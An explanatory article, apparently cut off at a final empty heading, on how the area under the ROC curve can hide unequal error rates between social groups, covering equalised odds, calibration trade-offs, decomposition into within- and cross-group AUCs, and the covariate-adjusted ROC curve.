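# How the area under the ROC curve can hide unfairness between groups, and the group-aware measures proposed

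## Scores, thresholds, the ROC curve and group fairness

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a classifier separates two kinds of case, such as abusive and civil comments, or patients with and without a disease. A value of 1 means that every case of the first kind scores higher than every case of the second, and random guessing gives 0.5. Radiologists were using AUC widely by the early 1980s, and it is now a standard measure in machine learning. It can mislead when people use it to check whether a classifier treats social groups alike, because a classifier with a high AUC can still raise far more false alarms about one group than another.

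### From a score to a decision

A website that wants to hold back abusive comments can use a classifier to give each comment a score, which is higher the more likely the comment is to be abusive. Abusive comments are called positive cases because they have the property the classifier looks for, and civil comments are called negative cases. To turn scores into decisions, the site also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a comment.

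Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, supplies scores of this kind. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion. In a sample in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment scores 0.9 out of 1.0. The publisher decides what happens to that comment. Talk, commenting software from Coral, lets publishers set their own toxicity threshold. The default is 0.8, so the sample comment would be above it. Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but research on its models produced several of the AUC-based measures of group fairness.

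Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here the share of abusive comments caught. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags, here the share of civil comments held back by mistake. The false negative rate, the share of abusive comments missed, is 1 minus the TPR.

Lowering the threshold can only flag more comments, so the shares of abuse caught and civil speech held back can rise or stay the same, but not fall. According to the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, the threshold should be higher the worse a false alarm is relative to a missed case. The ROC curve plots the TPR (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) for every threshold. In an example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), one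 threshold accepts 31% of the positives and rejects 94.6% of the negatives, which gives a point at an FPR of 0.054 and a TPR of 0.31. A threshold above every score gives the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, and a threshold below every score gives the top right corner, where it flags everything.

### Counting pairs

Suppose that six comments come in. The three abusive ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three civil ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving the threshold down past one score at a time gives the whole curve:

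| Threshold | Abusive comments flagged | Civil comments flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The curve is a staircase with height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

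The same number comes from a count that involves no curve. Three abusive and three civil comments make nine pairs. The abusive comment at 0.9 outscores all three civil ones, and so does the one at 0.7. The one at 0.4 outscores the civil comments at 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to the one at 0.6. That makes eight correctly ordered pairs out of nine. The match is no accident: divide the square around the curve into nine cells, with a column for each civil comment and a row for each abusive one, both in order of falling score, and a cell lies under the staircase exactly when its abusive comment outscores its civil comment. (Measured sideways, the one cell left over is an average of false positive rates across all levels of the TPR.)

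In general, m positives and n negatives make mn pairs. If C of those pairs are in the right order and T are ties, which count one half each, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{C + T/2}{mn}$$

AUC is the Mann-Whitney statistic divided by the number of positive-negative pairs, so it equals the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. Statisticians use the Mann-Whitney statistic to test whether values in one population tend to exceed those in another.

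Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, crediting earlier work by Green and Swets and by Bamber. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each image from the first group with each from the second gives 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. Counting each correctly ordered pair as one and each tie as one half gives a total of 2,642, and 2,642/2,958 is 0.893, exactly the area that the trapezoidal rule gives under the plotted curve. The standard error was 0.032, so an AUC from about a hundred cases is uncertain by several hundredths either way, which matters when a group in a test set is small.

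### Why AUC is popular

Part of the AUC's appeal is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Different publishers will use the same abuse score with different thresholds, and some will only use it to sort a moderator's queue. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that measuring such a model at one threshold can be misleading, since another threshold could change the result drastically.

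AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores in the example gives 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 for the abusive comments and 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 for the civil ones, and eight of the nine pairs are still in the right order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the general result by noting that a strictly increasing change of the scores preserves every "greater than" and every tie, so the counts C and T do not change. A change that creates new ties can change the AUC. If the site keeps only the decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 and discards the scores, the AUC of those decisions drops from 8/9 to 6/9.

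Because AUC ignores the scale of the scores, it can be used to compare models whose scores run over different ranges, but it can also miss differences in their decisions at a given threshold. The original and squared scores have the same AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the original scores catch two of the three abusive comments and hold back one civil comment, while the squared scores catch one abusive comment and hold back no civil ones. AUC also does not measure whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of abuse, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out.

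The AUC's remaining attraction is that it does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. If civil comments become ten times as common, with ten at each of the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are 90 pairs, of which 80 are in the right order, and the AUC is still 8/9. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, note this invariance. It holds because each axis of the ROC plot is a rate within one true class, so the relative size of the classes does not affect the curve. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, does depend on the ratio, and at a threshold of 0.5 it falls from two in three to two in twelve.

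The invariance holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If the new civil comments were quarrelsome and scored higher, the AUC would fall. A change in the mix of groups can also shift these distributions and so change the overall AUC, which is computed on all cases together, even if the model stays the same.

### Groups and conditions of fairness

A group is a set of cases that share a socially salient characteristic, such as the race of a defendant or the sex of a patient. Comments are often grouped by their subject. Borkan and colleagues compare comments that mention a particular identity with the rest of the test data, which they call the background. They were concerned with classifiers that had learned to associate words such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity because abusive comments often target the people those words describe. These classifiers give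 civil comments containing such words scores that are too high.

The base rate of a group is the share of its cases that are positive. Base rates often differ between groups, which causes much of the difficulty in defining fairness.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires the TPR and the FPR to each be the same in every group. For the comment filter, the identity a comment mentions must not affect an abusive comment's chance of being detected or a civil comment's chance of being held back. One advantage of equalised odds is that a perfectly accurate classifier always meets it. When base rates differ, such a classifier violates the older requirement to flag the same share of every group.

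Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal TPRs. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positive outcome is favourable, such as repaying a loan. Equal TPRs then give people who would repay the same chance of getting the loan, whichever group they belong to. In an abuse filter, the positive label is unfavourable. Equal FPRs are needed there to keep the filter from wrongly removing one group's civil comments more often than another's, and equal opportunity does not require them.

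Both conditions apply to decisions made at a threshold, and Hardt and colleagues extend equalised odds to the score itself. A score satisfies equalised odds if its distribution is the same in every group among cases with the same true label. Any common threshold, meaning one cut-off for all groups, then gives every group the same TPR and the same FPR.

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, a share r of the cases with score r be positive. For example, of the comments scored 0.8, 80% should be abusive, both among those that mention a given identity and among the rest. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, the same score implies different risks in different groups, so anyone acting on the score has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

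### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues considered three fairness conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score among positives must be the same in every group, and so must the average score among negatives. They proved that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

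$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

Balance requires the same x and the same y in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. A score that satisfies equalised odds has the same distribution for each label in every group, and therefore the same averages. The theorem therefore also rules out combining equalised odds with calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

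The result bore on a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, using an identity that holds at any threshold:

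$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that a threshold gives both groups a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 (round numbers for illustration). The FPR must then be about 0.42 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. Because the reoffending rates differ, equal PPVs mean that the groups must differ in FPR, TPR or both.

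According to *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a score calibrated within groups can still give equal TPRs and FPRs at one threshold, but only if the two groups' ROC curves meet at exactly those rates, which is unlikely in practice. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study how far relaxed versions of the two criteria can coexist. These results do not determine which criterion should take priority. Chouldechova insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and whoever uses a score has to decide which errors matter most and who bears them.

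To make that decision they need to know each group's error rates, which an AUC does not give. Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, reports an overall AUC of 0.623 for a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with 0.625 for African American patients and 0.619 for Caucasian patients. Although the group figures are almost equal, a hospital could not use them to work out how many patients in either group the model would wrongly flag at a given threshold. If a score satisfies equalised odds, every group has the same AUC. A high AUC alone does not show how unequally a model treats two groups.

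## How the overall AUC depends on the mix of groups

The overall AUC compares every positive case with every negative case, regardless of group. In the earlier example of six comments, suppose that the abusive comment at 0.9 and the civil one at 0.6 mention a particular identity, and that the other four comments are the background. Of the nine abusive-civil pairs, one lies within the identity group, four lie within the background and four cross between them. The model ranks every pair within the identity group and within the background correctly, so the AUC within each is 1. Its only mistake is to rank an abusive background comment, at 0.4, below the identity group's civil comment, at 0.6. Because that pair crosses between the groups, the mistake lowers only the overall AUC, to 8/9.

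### A weighted average of four AUCs

Let α be the group's share of all positives and β its share of all negatives. If someone draws one positive and one negative at random, both come from the group with chance αβ and both from the background with chance (1 − α)(1 − β). The positive comes from the group and the negative from the background with chance α(1 − β), and the reverse happens with chance (1 − α)β. The overall AUC is therefore

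$$\text{AUC} = \alpha\beta\,A_{GG} + (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\,A_{BB} + \alpha(1-\beta)\,A_{GB} + (1-\alpha)\beta\,A_{BG}$$

The first letter of each subscript shows where the positive comes from and the second shows where the negative comes from, with G for the group and B for the background. A_GG and A_BB are the within-group AUCs. A_GB and A_BG are the cross-group AUCs, which Kallus and Zhou call xAUC. For the six comments, α and β are both 1/3, and the formula gives 1/9 + 4/9 + 2/9 + (2/9 × 1/2) = 8/9.

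Proposition 1 in Kallus and Zhou's paper is this decomposition for any number of groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove it again in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* and present it as the first formal decomposition, although Kallus and Zhou had published theirs six years earlier. Sudjianto and Liu's toy example also has six cases and an overall AUC of 8/9, but the mistake is inside one cluster, whose within-group AUC is 0.5. The same overall AUC can therefore come from a model that makes mistakes within a group or from one that makes them only between groups.

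Sudjianto and Liu contrast AUC with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Each case has its own squared gap, so the overall Brier score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, and always lies between the best and worst group scores. The overall AUC can fall outside the range of the within-group AUCs because it also includes pairs of cases from different groups.

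Small groups have almost no weight in this average. If a group contains 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, its within-group pairs make up only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of all pairs. Pairs within the background make up 98.01%, and cross-group pairs make up 1.98%. If the model went from ranking the group's own cases perfectly to ranking them exactly backwards, with the cross-group AUCs unchanged, the overall AUC would drop by 0.0001. The standard error in Hanley and McNeil's example was about 300 times as large as that drop. Nearly all of a small group's influence on the overall AUC comes from comparisons with the background.

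### The shifted-group example

In the following example, the model ranks comments equally well within the group and within the background. Scores can be any number and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Civil comments have a mean score of 0 in the background and 1 in the group, and abusive comments have means of 2 and 3, respectively. The means for civil and abusive comments are two points apart in both, but the model adds one point to every comment that mentions the identity. This score shift gives the group a higher false positive rate than the background at any common threshold.

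The difference between two independent scores of this kind is normal with a variance of 2. If the positive's mean is d higher than the negative's, the positive scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Within each group d is 2, so both within-group AUCs are 0.921. Across groups, d is 3 for a group positive and a background negative, which gives 0.983, and 1 for a background positive and a group negative, which gives 0.760.

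Three mixes of the two groups then produce three overall AUCs:

| Group's share of positives | Group's share of negatives | Pairs within one group (AUC 0.921) | Group positive, background negative (AUC 0.983) | Background positive, group negative (AUC 0.760) | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% | 9% | 9% | 0.912 |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.941 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.852 |

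The model is the same in all three rows, and it would give any particular comment the same score in each.

In the first row, the two kinds of cross-group pair are equally common. The overall AUC is slightly below 0.921 because the shift raises the AUC by 0.062 for one kind and lowers it by 0.161 for the other.

The overall AUC of 0.941 in the second row is higher than either within-group AUC. In that row, half of all abusive comments but only a tenth of civil ones come from the group, so mentioning the identity is itself evidence of abuse, and the extra point added to the group's scores helps rank abusive comments above civil ones. Nearly half of all pairs match an abusive comment from the group with a civil one from the background, which is the easiest kind of pair to rank correctly. The model is no better at telling abusive comments from civil ones within the group or within the background.

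With these distributions, the overall AUC exceeds 0.921 whenever the ratio of α(1 − β) to (1 − α)β is more than about 2.6. This ratio equals the group's odds of being positive divided by the background's odds. It is 1 in the first row, 9 in the second and 1/9 in the third. A score shift towards the group with the higher base rate can therefore raise the overall AUC, and a shift towards the group with the lower base rate reduces it.

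This matters for fairness when developers choose between models by overall AUC. Removing the shift would give both groups the same score distributions, so the score would satisfy equalised odds, and all four component AUCs would be 0.921. The overall AUC would then be 0.921 for every mix, which is higher than before in the first and third rows but 0.020 lower in the second. In the second case, a developer who looked only at the overall AUC would keep the shifted model and its unequal error rates. The shift also has a statistical justification in that case. If the unshifted score is the only evidence about a comment besides its group, ranking comments by their true probability of abuse requires adding about 1.1 points (half the natural logarithm of 9) to the group's scores. This is another example of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and choosing by overall AUC favours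 calibration here.

### Why class balance cancels and group balance does not

Changing the ratio of positives to negatives leaves the AUC unchanged only if every kind of comment within a class grows by the same factor. For example, the first row of the table could describe 1,000 abusive comments, 100 from the group and 900 from the background. If all abuse increases ninefold, the counts become 900 and 8,100. The group still has 10% of the positives, and the overall AUC is still 0.912. If only abuse that mentions the identity increases ninefold, the counts become 900 and 900, as in the second row. The group then has half of the positives, and the overall AUC rises to 0.941.

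In practice, a change in prevalence seldom affects every group equally. A group's share of the positives is its share of all cases multiplied by its base rate and divided by the overall base rate (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026, *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*). Its share of the negatives is calculated the same way, with the proportions of negative cases in place of the base rates. The weights in the decomposition usually change when one group's base rate changes or a group grows relative to the others.

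The same difficulty arises in medicine when doctors apply a risk marker in a population where the disease is rarer or more common. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) points out that the conventional adjustment assumes that the TPR and FPR carry over. Under a common threshold, the overall TPR is an average of the groups' TPRs weighted by their shares of the positives, so it carries over only if those shares stay the same or the groups' TPRs are equal. The same is true of the FPR and the shares of the negatives.

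### Comparing AUCs across sites and years

In a study of chest X-rays, the overall AUC was higher than the AUC within either group. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both sources together, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

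Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of those from NIH. In the full data, Mount Sinai had 91% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, so about 73% of all positive-negative pairs combined a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. If the test images had roughly the same proportions, the network must have scored the positive higher in about 98% of those pairs to reach an overall AUC of 0.931.

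It could do much of that by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained separate networks to identify the source of a radiograph, and these were right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two sources. A score based only on group membership orders every favourable cross-group pair (share α) correctly and every unfavourable one (share β) wrongly, and it ties on every within-group pair, so its AUC is 1/2 + (α − β)/2. With the Mount Sinai shares, this is 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images when they ranked radiographs by hospital alone.

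The network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana University, but this drop does not show that the network ranks patients worse in Indiana than in New York. The 0.931 included easy comparisons between hospitals, and the Indiana test had none. Within each of the two hospitals it had trained on, the network's AUC was below 0.815. The Indiana test can't settle how well the network works there, because it had only 39 positive radiographs and the AUC's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

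Zech and colleagues also tested the effect of prevalence directly. They drew training cohorts with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC on new images from the two hospitals was higher than with an even division. There was no such gain on images from Indiana. A separate network was trained on each cohort, so this experiment combines the effect of the mix on the measurement with its effect on what the network learned, whereas in the shifted-group example the model is fixed and only the measurement changes.

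In the most extreme case, a score has an overall AUC above 0.5 but no predictive value within any group. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), which is about predicting where points such as mineral deposits or trees occur, simulates a square made of two regions. One region has more points than the other, but the points are spread evenly within each. When a point's horizontal position is used as the score, the AUC is 0.73 over the whole square but 0.47 and 0.50 within the two regions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts.

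The overall AUC can also fall over time while the model improves within each group, because the mix of comments changes. Suppose that a site's comments match the first row of the table one year and the third row the next. Suppose also that the site installs a better model, which increases the gap between the mean scores of abusive and civil comments from 2 to 2.2 within each group. Both within-group AUCs rise from 0.921 to 0.940, but the overall AUC falls from 0.912 to 0.880.

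The groups within a class can also be types of failure, not just social groups. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study verifiers, which are programs that check whether an AI system's output is correct. A verifier that detects one type of failure perfectly can appear to get worse just because the system it checks has improved and the mix of remaining failures has changed.

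Testing two models on the same data removes some of these problems, but Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that one score can have a higher AUC than another in every group and still have a lower AUC on a mixture of the groups. One of their examples has three groups with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Score A ranks perfectly within each group but places every case in one group above every case in the next. Score B has an AUC of 17/24, or about 0.71, whatever the mix. Score A's AUC is higher than that in each group alone (1) and in an equal mix of any two (0.75), but it falls to 0.67 in an equal mix of all three, which is lower than score B's.

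They also looked for such reversals in real data, using 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four test sets. They scored the answers with 35 methods of estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. On the half of the data set aside for confirmation, 239 of the 595 pairs of methods had the same winner on all four test sets. For 66 of these 239 pairs, some mix of the test sets reversed the result. In one case, a method based on the probability of the whole answer beat another called NLI degree by at least 0.014 on every test set and by 0.080 when the four had equal weight, but lost by 0.079 under another mix.

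Many of these reversals are fragile. Of the 62 that Movahhedrad and colleagues found in one half of the data, only 13 held in the confirmation half under all three definitions of a correct answer. In a second study, with four families of image corruption as the groups, all 15 comparisons with a consistent winner kept that winner under every mix, so a consistent winner is not always at risk of a reversal. Checking for reversals requires both the within-group and the cross-group AUCs. With these, analysts can recompute the overall AUC for any mix, and so compare two sites or two years as if they had the same mix.

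### Attributing AUC to pairs

When an overall AUC looks low, developers usually want to know which cases lowered it. In *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022) observe that AUC is a sum over pairs of cases, not over individual cases. Their example has three slices of data, each with one positive and one negative. The slices have AUCs of 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3, but the overall AUC is 8/9 because it also counts pairs across slices.

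Fixing the bad slice can lower the overall AUC. The slice's negative example scores 0.3 and its positive example scores 0.2. Changing these scores to 0.6 and 0.7 raises the slice's AUC from 0 to 1, but the negative at 0.6 now outscores the positives at 0.5 in the other two slices, so the overall AUC drops to 7/9. A team that improves its model for one group may therefore see its overall AUC fall because of how high that group's scores are relative to everyone else's.

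The attribution method gives each pair a credit of 1, one half or 0, as in the AUC count. Developers can sort the pairs into a grid, with a row for each group of positives and a column for each group of negatives. The average credit in a cell is the AUC for that combination, with within-group AUCs on the diagonal and cross-group AUCs elsewhere. To measure a single case, Tafvizi and colleagues split each pair's credit equally between its two members, then average the case's share over all its pairs.

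Tafvizi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on US census data to predict which adults earn more than $50,000 a year. Its overall AUC was 0.88. For pairs of a married high earner and an unmarried low earner with little capital gain, the AUC was 0.992. For pairs of a well-educated, unmarried high earner and a married low earner, it was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. Being married raised a person's score so much that a married low earner could score higher than an unmarried high earner. To find such combinations without listing them in advance, they fitted a decision tree that predicts from both people's features whether the model will order a pair correctly.

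A second grid counts the wrongly ordered pairs in each cell. These counts, divided by the total number of pairs, add up to 1 − AUC, so they show where an improvement would raise the overall AUC most. On data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, the model almost always failed to rank defaulted loans with the best credit grade, A, above repaid loans with the worst, G, but these pairs were only 1% of the total. Pairs in which both loans had grade C had an AUC of 0.56 and made up 9% of the total, so they contained four times as many errors as the pairs of A and G loans.

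This count is useful for raising the overall AUC, but it measures fairness poorly because a small group contributes few errors however badly the model performs on it. The grid of averages avoids this problem, although the estimate for a cell with few pairs is noisy.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Biostatisticians met the same problem in medical tests, whose results often vary with characteristics they call covariates, such as age, sex or the laboratory that runs the test. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposed a curve that compares people only with others who have the same value of the covariate.

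Each point on the curve corresponds to one FPR, say 5%. At that FPR, each group gets its own threshold, set so that 5% of the group's negatives score above it. The height of the curve there is the share of all positives who score above their own group's threshold. This equals the average of the groups' TPRs, weighted by their shares of the positives. An ordinary ROC curve uses one threshold for all groups at each point, so the groups' FPRs can differ.

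An equivalent method requires no thresholds. It replaces each score with its percentile among the negatives of the same group and draws an ordinary ROC curve from the percentiles. In the shifted-group example, this cancels the extra point, because a group comment at 2 has the same percentile as a background comment at 1.

For two groups the area under the adjusted curve is

$$\text{adjusted AUC} = \alpha\,A_{GG} + (1-\alpha)\,A_{BB}$$

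Weighting each group's within-group AUC by its share of the positives gives the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative from the same group. This average excludes cross-group pairs, and in the shifted-group example it is 0.921 for all three mixes. If a group has 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, its within-group AUC has a weight of 1% in this average, compared with 0.01% in the overall AUC.

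Janes and Pepe's main example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. PSA rises with age, and men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, so part of the test's performance on an ordinary ROC curve is due to age alone. Janes and Pepe used data from the Physicians' Health Study to compare 429 men who developed the disease within 12 years with 1,287 who did not. The researchers who assembled the sample had matched each man who developed it with three men within a year of his age who did not. With thresholds that kept the FPR at 5% at every age, PSA detected 27% of the cancers, and with the FPR at 2.5% it detected 18%. PSA's ability to distinguish men who developed cancer from those who did not varied little with age.

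The adjustment is still necessary after matching by age. Matching gives both classes the same mix of ages, as in the first row of the shifted-group table, and using a single threshold for all ages then makes the test look worse than it is at any given age.

*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) shows how much the ordinary and adjusted curves can differ when the covariate is continuous. In one set of examples, the covariate raises the test result equally in sick and healthy people, and the chosen distributions imply an adjusted AUC of 0.722 throughout. The ordinary AUC is 0.701 when the covariate has no association with the disease and 0.915 when sick people tend to have higher values of it. When healthy people tend to have the higher values, the ordinary AUC is 0.376, so the test looks worse than guessing even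 though it works at every value of the covariate.

The adjustment is now routine enough to have its own software, including the R package *ROCnReg* (2020). Studies that span several hospitals use the same idea. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) describes a centre-adjusted AUC, which averages the AUCs of the individual hospitals, weighting each by that hospital's share of the cases. The adjustment also removed all but one of the 66 reversals between language-model scores when Movahhedrad and colleagues ranked each score against the negatives from the same test set.

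However, the adjusted curve can miss serious unfairness, because it removes the effect of score shifts between groups along with the cross-group pairs. If the model added ten points to the group's scores instead of one, a common threshold of 5 would flag practically every civil comment in the group and almost no abusive comment in the background, but the adjusted AUC would still be 0.921.

The adjusted AUC can also hide a group that the model ranks badly. If the within-group AUC is 0.95 in the background and 0.60 in a group with 5% of the positives, the adjusted AUC is 0.93. If the group's share of the positives rises to 30%, the adjusted AUC falls to 0.85 with no change in the model. Dropping the cross-group pairs therefore makes the result independent of the mix only when the within-group AUCs are equal. Unlike the overall AUC, the adjusted AUC always lies between the lowest and highest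 within-group AUCs.

Groups with equal FPRs can still have different TPRs. If a test discriminates better in some groups, those groups have higher TPRs at the thresholds used for the adjusted curve, but the curve shows only the average TPR. Janes and Pepe mention an alternative that fixes the false negative rate in every group and averages the FPRs instead. The two versions give the same curve if the covariate does not affect discrimination, but generally not otherwise.

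Whether to leave out the cross-group pairs depends on how people will use the score. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider an average of within-group AUCs appropriate when the rankings are only used to compare cases within a group, and the overall AUC appropriate when one score ranks cases across groups. A clinic that sets a separate PSA threshold for each age compares only patients of the same age. A website that applies one abuse threshold to every comment compares comments across groups, so the adjusted curve describes thresholds that the website does not use.

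## False positive rates at a fixed true positive rate

False positive rates also give the AUC of the six comments in the first example. Suppose the site sets its threshold just below the score of each of the three abusive comments in turn. It holds back no civil comments at thresholds just below 0.9 and 0.7, and one of the three just below 0.4. The three FPRs (0, 0 and 1/3) average 1/9, so the AUC is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9.

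The same thing happens with any set of scores that has no ties. When the threshold sits just below a positive case, the FPR is the share of negatives that outscore that case. Averaging this over all the positives gives the share of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, which is 1 − AUC. Each time the threshold passes another positive, the TPR also rises by the same amount, so an average over the positives is an average over all levels of the TPR:

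$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \int_0^1 \text{FPR}(v)\,dv$$

Here FPR(v) is the FPR at the threshold that gives a TPR of v. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this identity in Theorem 1 of *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. The other half of the theorem concerns precision.

An AUC of 0.921 therefore means an average FPR of 7.9%. A deployed system runs at a single TPR, where the FPR can be far from that average. In the background of the shifted-group example, the FPR is 2% at a TPR of 50%, 24% at 90% and 63% at 99%. A site that catches 90% of abuse holds back three times as many civil comments as it would at the average FPR. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports a related objection from critics of AUC, that parts of the curve correspond to settings nobody would realistically use.

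Two groups with equal AUCs have the same average FPR across all TPRs, provided that each group has its own threshold for reaching each TPR. Their FPRs can still differ widely at a particular TPR or when both groups share one threshold.

### Common and separate thresholds

In the shifted-group example, the model adds one point to the score of every comment that mentions the identity. At a threshold of 0.718, it catches 90% of the abusive background comments and holds back 24% of the civil ones. At the same threshold, it catches 99% of the abusive comments in the group and holds back 61% of the civil ones. The AUC is 0.921 within the background and within the group.

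To get a TPR of 90% in both groups, the site needs two thresholds, 0.718 for the background and 1.718 for the group. The FPR is then 24% in both. A developer might instead choose one threshold that gives an overall TPR of 90%, but that threshold depends on the mix of groups. If half of all abuse mentions the identity, the threshold is about 1.06, and the background's TPR drops to 83%.

| Thresholds | Background TPR | Background FPR | Group TPR | Group FPR |
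|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.718 for everyone | 90% | 24% | 99% | 61% |
| 1.06 for everyone | 83% | 14% | 97% | 48% |
| 0.718 and 1.718 | 90% | 24% | 90% | 24% |

Groups should be compared at the thresholds the system will use. The first two rows therefore apply to the website, which has a single cut-off, and the third applies to a system that sets a threshold for each group, as the clinic does with its PSA threshold for each age. Separate thresholds also help to identify the cause of a gap. If a gap in FPR at a common threshold disappears when each group has its own threshold, as it does here, a shift in scores caused it, and changing the thresholds can remove it. If a gap remains, the model separates positives from negatives differently in the two groups at that TPR, and no choice of thresholds will give both groups that TPR and the same FPR.

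Separate thresholds require knowing each case's group when the decision is made, and the law sometimes forbids them. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other grounds, so a lender with a separate credit threshold for each race would clearly face legal trouble. FPRs calculated with separate thresholds may therefore describe a system that cannot legally be used.

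Plotting an ROC curve for each group can give false reassurance. Fairlearn includes a function that draws one curve per group and labels it with its AUC. For the shifted-group example, it would draw two identical curves, because an ROC curve does not show which threshold produced each point. The common threshold of 0.718 gives an FPR of 24% for the background and 61% for the group. Marking both points on the plot would show the gap.

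### Equal AUCs from different curves

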